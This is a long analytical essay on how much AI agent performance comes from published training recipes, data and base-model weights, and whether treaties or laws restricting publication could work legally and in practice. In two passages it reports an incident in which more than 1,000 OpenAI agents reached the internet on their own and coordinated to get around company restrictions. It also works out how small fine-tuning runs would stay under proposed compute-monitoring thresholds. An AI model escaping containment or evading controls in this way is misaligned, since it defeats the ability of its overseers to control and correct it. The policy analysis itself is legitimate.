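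Even an accurate first score doesn't show how much a model can gain from training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in an OLMo model's pretraining. Two checkpoints began at 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

The size of each share also depends on the order in which one counts. Fu and colleagues' OpenSWE experiments are a good example, because they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 model on two sets of trajectories:

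| Base model | SWE-rebench trajectories | OpenSWE trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 50.2% | 62.4% |
| 72 billion parameters | 63.4% | 66.0% |

Moving from the worst combination to the best adds 15.8 points. If the team switches to the larger model first, the model adds 13.2 points and the data 2.6. If it switches the data first, the data add 12.2 points and the model 3.6. The larger model therefore accounts for either 84% or 23% of the improvement, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives 8.4 points for the model and 7.4 for the data, but averaging is only a convention. Measuring the effect of swapping one ingredient while keeping the rest is more informative.

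### Random rewards

The best-known evidence that researchers give recipes too much credit comes from mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, under different reward rules, some of which were deliberately useless or wrong. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| The program rewards an answer if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
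|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a final answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Correct rewards thus added only 7.7 points more than rewards assigned by coin toss. Someone who saw only the first row would probably have credited the whole gain to learning from correct answers. The useless rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse, though correct rewards helped OLMo.

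Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when its rewards were random and so favoured no particular answer. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. The model often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%.

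This habit can't explain all of the gain from coin tosses. At those accuracies, raising code use from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points, and using code every time would add 11.5, roughly half the gain.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer test, it reproduced none of the problems. When Wu and colleagues trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat format, which had lowered its starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points without any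 training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt, a standard that some published gains may not meet.

Memorised answers are probably not the full explanation either. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that useless rewards can also help when the model has not seen the test. Mao and colleagues found this on newly generated arithmetic problems. Assigning rewards by coin toss raised one OLMo checkpoint's score from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5% in four of eight runs. The effect was erratic, and at some later checkpoints the training made the model worse on average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards and consider the cause unresolved.

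On any of these explanations, most of the MATH-500 gain came from something the Qwen model had before reinforcement learning began. Correct rewards still mattered, since they had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data. Results from Qwen models alone are weak evidence of how a method would work on other models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. The same caution applies to DAPO and Klear.

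### What a report should disclose

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, reviewed more than 150 studies and system reports to work out how researchers should attribute gains. They list common assumptions that lead to mistakes and the facts a developer should publish to prevent each one. Four of these matter most for rebuilt agents:

| Assumption | Why it misleads | What to report |
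|---|---|---|
| The training algorithm explains the gain | Projects with the same algorithm use different questions, teachers and checks | Source of questions, author of the traces, rewards, scaffold and budget |
| Harder data are better | A problem can be impossible for one base model and trivial for another | Base model, number of attempts, success rate and date of the estimate |
| More data mean better coverage | The mixture, filters and teacher determine what the student inherits | Sources, teacher, filters and checks for leaked test questions |
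| A higher score means a better model | The developer may have allowed more computation per question or changed the test | Training compute, computation per answer and test procedure |

Li and colleagues point out that the reports on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5, Qwen3 and Mistral's Magistral describe much the same methods, so the algorithm is unlikely to explain the differences between those models. It is easy to assume otherwise because developers publish their algorithms more fully than anything else. Klear would not meet the rules, because its team names few of its teacher models.

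Even with a published recipe, someone still has to swap one ingredient at a time to measure how much each contributes to the result. Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers test more than one family of models, include random rewards as a control and use benchmarks newer than the model. A report that followed all this advice would also give outsiders a better recipe, though they most need to know where the tasks and examples came from.

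### The same recipe on different base models

*LIMO*'s traces were far more useful to a newer Qwen model than to an older one of the same size. Researchers have made similar comparisons for software agents, applying one recipe or dataset to two models of different strength:

| Recipe or dataset | Benchmark | Weaker starting model | Stronger starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-TRACE, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-4B: 38.9% | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 63.5% |
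| 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent-LM, 32 billion parameters: 40.2% | Kimi-Dev, 72 billion parameters: 48.6% |

In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), the better base model added 24.6 points to the score. Extra computation at run time added another 7.7 points for that model but only 1.8 for the smaller one. The second comparison, from *Kimi-Dev* (2025), is harder to interpret because Moonshot's model was larger and had already been trained separately in software repair.

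Both comparisons involve models of different sizes. *How2Everything* (2026) isolates the effect of pretraining by applying one recipe to successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The task was to write instructions for everyday procedures. Supervised fine-tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every stage of pretraining, while the gain from reinforcement learning rose from 3.6 points a tenth of the way through to 20.3 at the end. The recipe also relied on other models, since the judge that gave the rewards was a Qwen model trained on 73,000 of GPT-5's assessments.

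Yu and colleagues found that a base model's strength also predicts how good an agent its developer will make from it. They replayed successful repairs by strong agents to find the first action after which all the tests passed, then measured the probability that each of ten base models assigned to that action. Ranking the base models by this probability gave almost the same order as ranking the ten finished models on SWE-bench Verified (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). Scores on a common test of short programming exercises had a correlation of −0.39. Companies with strong base models may also be better at post-training, so their recipes could explain some of the match.

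The base model seems to limit what a recipe can add. The recipe is still essential, as Klear's large gains in software repair show, but a group with an average recipe and a strong base model will usually do better than one with an excellent recipe and a weak base model.

### Teachers and scaffolds

The choice of teacher matters less than one might expect. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four teacher models solve the same command-line tasks in the same scaffold, then trained two Qwen3 students on 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher.

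| Teacher | Teacher's own score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Changing the teacher moved a student's score by about 5 points, while the larger student scored about 10 points higher than the smaller one with any teacher. The weakest teacher produced the highest student scores, apparently because it inspected files before changing them, which gave the student more to imitate. When Yang and colleagues stopped the larger student from learning those inspection steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%.

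The experiment may understate the benefit of strong teachers, because it used only tasks that all four teachers could solve. The students therefore didn't learn from Claude's advantage on harder tasks. Even so, a group that lost access to the best closed models could probably manage with an open one.

Estimates for scaffolds vary enormously. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports almost the opposite for three open-weight models in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, and the choice of model 2.7%. (Most of the rest was due to differences between tasks and to chance. The three models were also similar in strength, so the second figure doesn't mean that models hardly matter.)

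A likely explanation is that an unsuitable scaffold can severely impair a model's performance, while several good ones work about equally well. Stronger models also seem less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. A scaffold of about 100 lines reached 76.8%. Since anyone can write or copy 100 lines, restricting scaffolds would accomplish very little.

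### A world without released weights

Imagine that no developer had ever released weights, but that every paper, dataset and environment had appeared as it did. Companies would still sell access to their models. Some of the projects in the earlier sections could have gone ahead, and others could not:

| Project | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2 and *nanochat* | Survive | Both start from an untrained network |
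| Apertus 1.0 and Covenant-72B | Survive | Their developers pretrained them from scratch |
| Olmo 3 | Survives, perhaps slightly weaker | It has its own base model, but Qwen models wrote some of its training text |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Survives | Microsoft used its own base model and no teacher |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Base model survives, but the agent needs new teachers | Open-weight models wrote many of its trajectories |
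| *s1* | Fails | A closed Gemini model could still write the traces, but there would be no Qwen model to train |
| DAPO and Klear | Fail | Both started from Qwen models |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, the OpenSWE agents and SWE-HERO | Fail | Both the student and the main teacher were open-weight models |

Most of the surviving projects produced base models or reasoning models, and those that produced capable agents were run by large companies. Smaller groups built all their agents from someone else's weights. Some started from weights that had already been trained beyond pretraining. For example, Ludwig and colleagues built SWE-HERO from the version of Qwen2.5-Coder that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

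A missing teacher model would be easier to replace than a missing base model. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 trajectories, most of them generated by GLM-5.2. Zhipu AI could have published those trajectories without releasing the model, or other groups could have bought similar ones through a paid service if its terms allowed it. But a few hundred thousand trajectories are too few to make a base model, so a group without one would have to pretrain its own. That would cost roughly $2 million for a model like Olmo 3, which would be a weaker starting point than the best Qwen models.

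The failures in the table are therefore not permanent. They would mostly narrow the group that could build an agent from anyone with a few good graphics cards to organisations with a few million dollars or access to a public supercomputer.

The thought experiment is too generous, because without released weights many of the papers would not exist either. The DAPO team worked out the details missing from DeepSeek's report by experimenting on a Qwen model, and nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review also relied on a Qwen model. Outsiders could build on released weights and use them to discover which methods work. Without the weights, the remaining public recipes would probably have been worse.

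### Rediscovering o1

Reasoning models provide a rough test of the opposite case, in which a developer keeps the method secret. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, and Moonshot described a similar approach in its Kimi k1.5 report the same month.

The case for independent discovery is good because most of the ingredients were public. STaR, a 2022 method, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO before o1 appeared. Gupta and Joshi trace the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe, published two months before R1. The later reports on Qwen3 and Magistral are much weaker evidence because their developers could read DeepSeek's report.

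OpenAI revealed that the approach worked when it announced that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that its results improved with more training and more time to think. A rival could then commit chips to the idea with much less risk of wasting them. Withholding a technical paper would not prevent this kind of leakage. Details may also have spread through employees or rumours. No public evidence establishes that they did, but it would be hard to rule out.

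Learning from o1's outputs is a less convincing explanation for the method itself, because OpenAI hid the full reasoning traces. The answers from OpenAI's models in DeepSeek's pretraining data may still have helped. The base model's low starting score on AIME doesn't rule this out, since Mao and colleagues' checkpoints had the same score but very different potential. Microsoft later trained MAI-Thinking-1 without such text, but it already knew which method to use.

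DeepSeek and Moonshot most likely worked out the method largely for themselves, helped by knowing that it could be done. If so, secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of about four months over companies that had strong base models, many chips and experienced researchers. Secrecy would have held back a university group for longer if DeepSeek had also kept the method secret, so o1, like GPT-2, is a poor guide to the effect of a rule covering every laboratory.

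## The argument that a tool-only regime must restrict publication

A company that keeps its own methods secret may gain only a few months. Some people who want strict controls on AI would instead bind every laboratory in every country. The argument that such a regime must cover publication has five premises:

1. A tool-only regime fails if people outside its supervision can build autonomous general agents.
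2. Published methods and data let them build such agents.
3. Limits on compute and on the release of weights don't stop them.
4. Limits on publication would stop them.
5. Stopping them is worth what those limits would cost.

The last premise depends on what researchers would lose and what courts would allow. The other four are mostly about what outsiders can do, so the evidence on recipes, datasets and environments is directly relevant to them.

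### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a rule of this kind. It is a full draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The treaty targets superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would let people keep using existing models, even as agents. A tool-only regime would be stricter on that point, but it would face the same problem of people training new systems in secret.

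The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto the decisions of its technical body. Article IV sets limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

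"Post-training" here includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think nobody can stop people from using those weights, but that governments could prevent large modifications.

The limit of 10²⁴ is low. Olmo 3's pretraining slightly exceeded it, so the Allen Institute could not have completed the run legally. Training Marin, K2-V2, the large Apertus model and Nemotron 3 Ultra would also have been illegal, while training SmolLM3 would have needed the inspectors' approval.

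Article V would give each country 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

Article VIII restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on decentralised training that could escape monitoring, and on better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted topic as either banned or controlled, meaning legal but monitored. Countries could not share or assist banned research, including by "teaching" or "publishing". Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

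Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing one. They argue that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting compute alone would still allow progress through algorithms. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Inspectors would therefore have to look for clusters a third as large every year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. A single advance can also cut compute needs suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut them about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. Someone might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than current methods.

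Inspectors would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in some organisations. This is practical only if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and estimated that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. They think only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

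Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a very different measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit certain AI systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks or "can easily be modified" to do so. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

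The Act would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Del Schlangen in the magazine Reason, and its criminal penalties would extend to people who did so recklessly. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Schlangen argues that this would outlaw models already in use, since the Act's sponsors have said that current models can automate research. Gao and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model, which can run small post-training jobs without help, might also qualify.

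The sponsors' summary and the 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, don't mention methods, datasets or publication. A newly published recipe could still make another developer's model illegal by making it easy to modify, as it could under Aguirre's definition of a passive system.

The Act's ban on possession could also cover weights that people have already downloaded, if the model has one of the listed traits. MIRI's draft would let people keep using such weights. The possession ban is broader, but police would struggle to find a file on a private disk.

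### How many outside agents a regime can tolerate

Most laws remain useful even when some people break them. Supporters of a tool-only regime do not fear a hobbyist's agent that repairs 40% of the problems in a software benchmark, and Aguirre's tiers would impose few duties on weak systems. If the first premise means that a single unsupervised agent of any quality defeats the regime, the regime has already failed, because anyone can download the weights of Klear's base model and the data to train it for similar work.

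Scher and colleagues reply that even one violation would be too many in the case of superintelligence. They compare their treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The world has survived those exceptions, but they think it would not survive one misaligned superintelligence, wherever somebody built it.

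That reply is strong if one shares their estimate of the danger, but it doesn't apply to the agents that outsiders build now. The harder cases include agents too weak to threaten anyone by themselves but good enough to help their owners build better ones. For this reason, MIRI's draft would stop development before AI could automate AI research. Leading companies' agents may be closer to causing serious harm. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Those agents came from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, so the incident is evidence of what capable agents may do, not of what outsiders can build.

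The premise is therefore more plausible in a narrower form, in which the regime fails if outsiders can build agents above some level of danger. Nobody knows where that level is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty about their own thresholds and set them low as a precaution.

### What outsiders can build from published material

For agents of middling ability, the second premise is well supported. Fu and colleagues' larger model solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified after training on two public collections of tasks. The obvious objection is that their recipe started from an Alibaba base model, and most of the compute had already been spent on training that model. On this view, the released weights are what let outsiders build agents, and the published methods and data only help them complete the training.

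This objection would be decisive if weights were still scarce, but people already have the Qwen models, and no new rule will take them away. The published material is what an outsider with those weights still needs to build a working agent. Klear's training raised Qwen3-8B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 8% to 39%. Part of that gain came from teaching the model to use the scaffold, which still counts because an agent has to be able to use its tools.

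The evidence that published materials are enough to rebuild an agent is much weaker for agents as good as those of the leading companies. The strongest agents built mostly from open or self-made ingredients came from Nvidia and Microsoft, which have thousands of chips and many experienced engineers. A regulator who worries only about the most capable agents therefore has less reason to fear a published recipe than a regulator who wants to prevent competent, ordinary agents.

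### What compute limits catch and what they miss

The argument against the third premise is that training a dangerous model takes so many chips that governments can simply monitor them. The arithmetic mostly supports this for pretraining.

Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s run at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The chips would then reach 10²² FLOP in

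10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ would take 100 times as long, about two years. Real runs are often slower. Olmo 3's pretraining ran at roughly 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. At that speed, 16 chips would need 19 days to reach 10²² and more than five years to reach 10²⁴.

Fine-tuning needs far less. At about 15,000 tokens each, 100,000 long trajectories contain about 1.5 billion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one pass through the data takes

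6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Job or limit | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at Olmo 3's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 trajectories, one pass | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 13 hours |
| The same, five passes | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.8 days |
| Monitoring begins | 10²² | 19 days |
| Ban on post-training | 10²³ | 6 months |
| Ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 5.3 years |

(Long trajectories take somewhat more computation than the formula gives, but not enough to change the comparison.)

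One pass uses about 1/35 of the compute that triggers monitoring and less than 1/300 of the post-training limit. A group with 16 unmonitored chips could turn an existing Qwen model into an agent over a weekend without telling anyone.

Reinforcement learning takes longer, but some of it would also escape the limits. The longest TMax runs, two days on eight machines, would take eight days on 16 chips if each machine had eight chips. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used about 101,000 chip-hours, which would take 16 chips almost nine months even if they had enough memory for the model. So compute limits at MIRI's levels would cover new base models and the largest reinforcement learning runs, but not imitation and modest reinforcement learning on weights that people already have.

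Aguirre's accounting includes the original model's compute, which would close part of this gap in principle. But the group would still have only 16 chips in a back room, and regulators would have to learn about the run some other way.

A limit on the quality of base models has a similar weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A developer under a limit based only on loss could keep making better agents from the same base model.

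### How fast the required compute falls

Better methods would also weaken the limits on pretraining. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take only 10²² after

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*) years.

With MIRI's threefold figure, *t* is about 4.2 years. A group with 16 chips could then train a model in weeks that would take it years today, and could do so without approval if it stayed just under the monitoring threshold.

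Newer evidence points to a faster decline. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is the score, *F* is the training compute and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, which measures how much extra compute helps, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share a recipe and differ in size. The average *k* was 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of

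exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year, which would shrink 10²⁴ to 10²² in 2.6 years.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year, depending on the Llama family. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to check.

That assumption may be wrong, and if so, compute limits would last much longer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested themselves.

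They found that the largest improvement, the move from the LSTM (an older kind of network) to the transformer, helps more as models grow. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the advantage of an early form of the transformer was a factor of about 350. On this evidence, people with few chips gain much less from better methods than large companies do. A cap on compute could even slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers might not notice an improvement that appears only in large runs.

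This is a good reason to doubt the 2.6-year estimate, but it doesn't fully restore the case for compute limits. The smallest runs in the study used around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a million times less than MIRI's monitoring threshold. For runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, just above the threshold, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 3,360-fold total gain over the same period, or about 2.1-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² |
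|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest estimate from Ho and colleagues | Never |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of 2023 | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate from Ho and colleagues | 2.6 |
| 50-fold | Highest estimate from Ho and colleagues | 1.2 |

Even a 2.1-fold rate may be too fast for the future, since most of that gain came from replacing the LSTM, a one-time change. But the study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although they cost much more to run. A tenfold gain covers one of the two orders of magnitude between 10²⁴ and 10²², and DeepSeek published a method for getting it.

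Researchers might also adapt to a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

The third premise is mostly right about adapting old weights, which compute limits barely restrict, but it is doubtful for new base models over the next few years. A treaty could stay effective longer by lowering its thresholds, but MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips is already about as low as inspectors could enforce. Scher and colleagues say clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

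### What limits on publication could stop

A group can already download everything it needs for the weekend fine-tuning job: a Qwen model, Raoof and colleagues' trajectories, and a free training library. A new ban would not remove existing copies. The fourth premise is therefore false if it is about agents at the current level.

A defender of the premise can answer that the aim is to keep outsiders from getting any further. There is decent evidence that outsiders rely on a steady supply of new publications. Klear used DAPO's changes within months, and the TMax team found that old trajectories can make a newer model worse. Efficiency gains also reach outsiders only if somebody publishes them or the outsiders rediscover them. Suppose the sixfold yearly gain is right for people who can read everything, and a ban would cut it to twofold for people working alone. The fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would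 then take them 6.6 years instead of 2.6. The twofold rate is invented, because nobody has measured how fast isolated groups improve, but a restriction could clearly delay outsiders by years if rediscovery is slow. The delay would be shorter if AI agents speed up rediscovery, as they have begun to do on a small scale with *nanochat*.

The effect would also depend on whom the rule covered. Leading American companies already keep many of their methods secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluation group METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A publication rule would change little at such a company. It would mainly affect those that have published the most useful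 recipes, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu AI, Nvidia, the Allen Institute and many universities. Several of these are Chinese, so if China did not adopt a similar rule, an American one would leave many of the sources of recipes unaffected.

MIRI's estimate of how few people matter is more convincing for frontier research than for adapting existing models. Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most people in the largest group could not invent a new training method, but many could follow a good one. Officials can interview 5,000 researchers but not several million programmers.

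Article VIII would also be hard to apply to the material that outsiders use most, because it mentions methods and research but not datasets or environments. Elsewhere the draft lists data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. The ban could therefore cover a paper on how to generate trajectories, but it might not cover a plain upload of 100,000 trajectories made with an old method.

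The exemption for specific applications would also require officials to decide whether each environment advances general abilities. Corecraft simulates a customer-support company, which looks like a specific application, yet training in it reportedly improved agents at other kinds of work. Training on OpenSWE's software tasks was followed by better scores in mathematics.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

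If a government limited publication but let companies continue their research, the companies would keep improving while everyone else fell behind. This is the main political objection to the fourth premise, because even a successful restriction would have this serious drawback. The companies' advantage could be large, since Gundlach and colleagues find that developers with the most compute already gain the most from new methods.

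Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse monitored chips and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave an aligned superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. Their treaty would prevent anyone from building superintelligence and give governments time to create better institutions. They also suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency to limit abuse.

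Their reply depends on stopping the research as well as the publication. If the ban worked, no company could pull ahead in secret, because no company could do the banned work. A tool-only regime like Aguirre's would instead leave licensed developers a narrow legal route to autonomous general systems. If it limited only publication, almost no one except a few companies and their regulators would know how the newest agents worked. Legislators could avoid this by banning the research too, but they would then have to police what people study inside every laboratory as well as what they publish.

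## Whether restrictions on publishing methods and data could be lawful and enforced

An American ban on publishing AI training methods would face an immediate challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, orders or licensing rules that stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. To justify one, the government generally has to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. It failed to show this in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

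Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint of this kind and that courts would presume it unconstitutional. They reach this conclusion although both want limits on dangerous AI and Scher worked on MIRI's draft treaty. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights. On either view, methods would be harder to restrict than weights.

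### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, asked the US Department of Energy to fact-check an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked from public sources and interviews. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act that covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

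In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal district judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, and that some of the information was already public. But he found that the article explained concepts that no public source did, and that it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its rights, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war.

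Supporters of secrecy in AI could use much of this reasoning, since a good training recipe also saves its readers from repeating other people's failures. But Warren could rely on a statute written for the information in question and on a weapon whose power nobody disputed. Mark and Scher point out that no comparable demonstration exists for AI. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is evidence that capable agents can misbehave, but it would not prove that publishing one more paper on reinforcement learning will surely cause irreparable damage.

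The case left the main question open because no higher court reviewed the order. In September 1979 a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, the government dropped its suit, and the magazine published the article in November. The meaning of the statute is also disputed. Warren held that its ban on "communicating" Restricted Data covers publishing, but the lawyer James Goodale argued in the New York Law Journal that it may not.

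Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and Mark and Scher think it would have to, because no agency now has the power to classify AI research. An agency with that power would have trouble keeping up with the research. Ordinary rulemaking involves two reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period, and approval of a standard form for collecting information from laboratories can take more than 200 days. By comparison, the DAPO team needed about two months to fill the gaps in DeepSeek's report. Prosecutions would also be awkward, because a public trial can reveal more of the secret.

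### Source code as speech

The encryption cases of the 1990s are closer to AI, because they were about software that people wanted to put on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export his paper, his source code or his plain-English instructions, although it later exempted the paper. Posting code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, but printing the same code in a book did not.

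In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose free-speech protection because it also has a practical function. They found the export licensing rules invalid because officials had unlimited discretion, could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge thought the rules regulated conduct, because most people export encryption code to use it.

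The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is still a good guide to how judges might reason, but it is not binding precedent.

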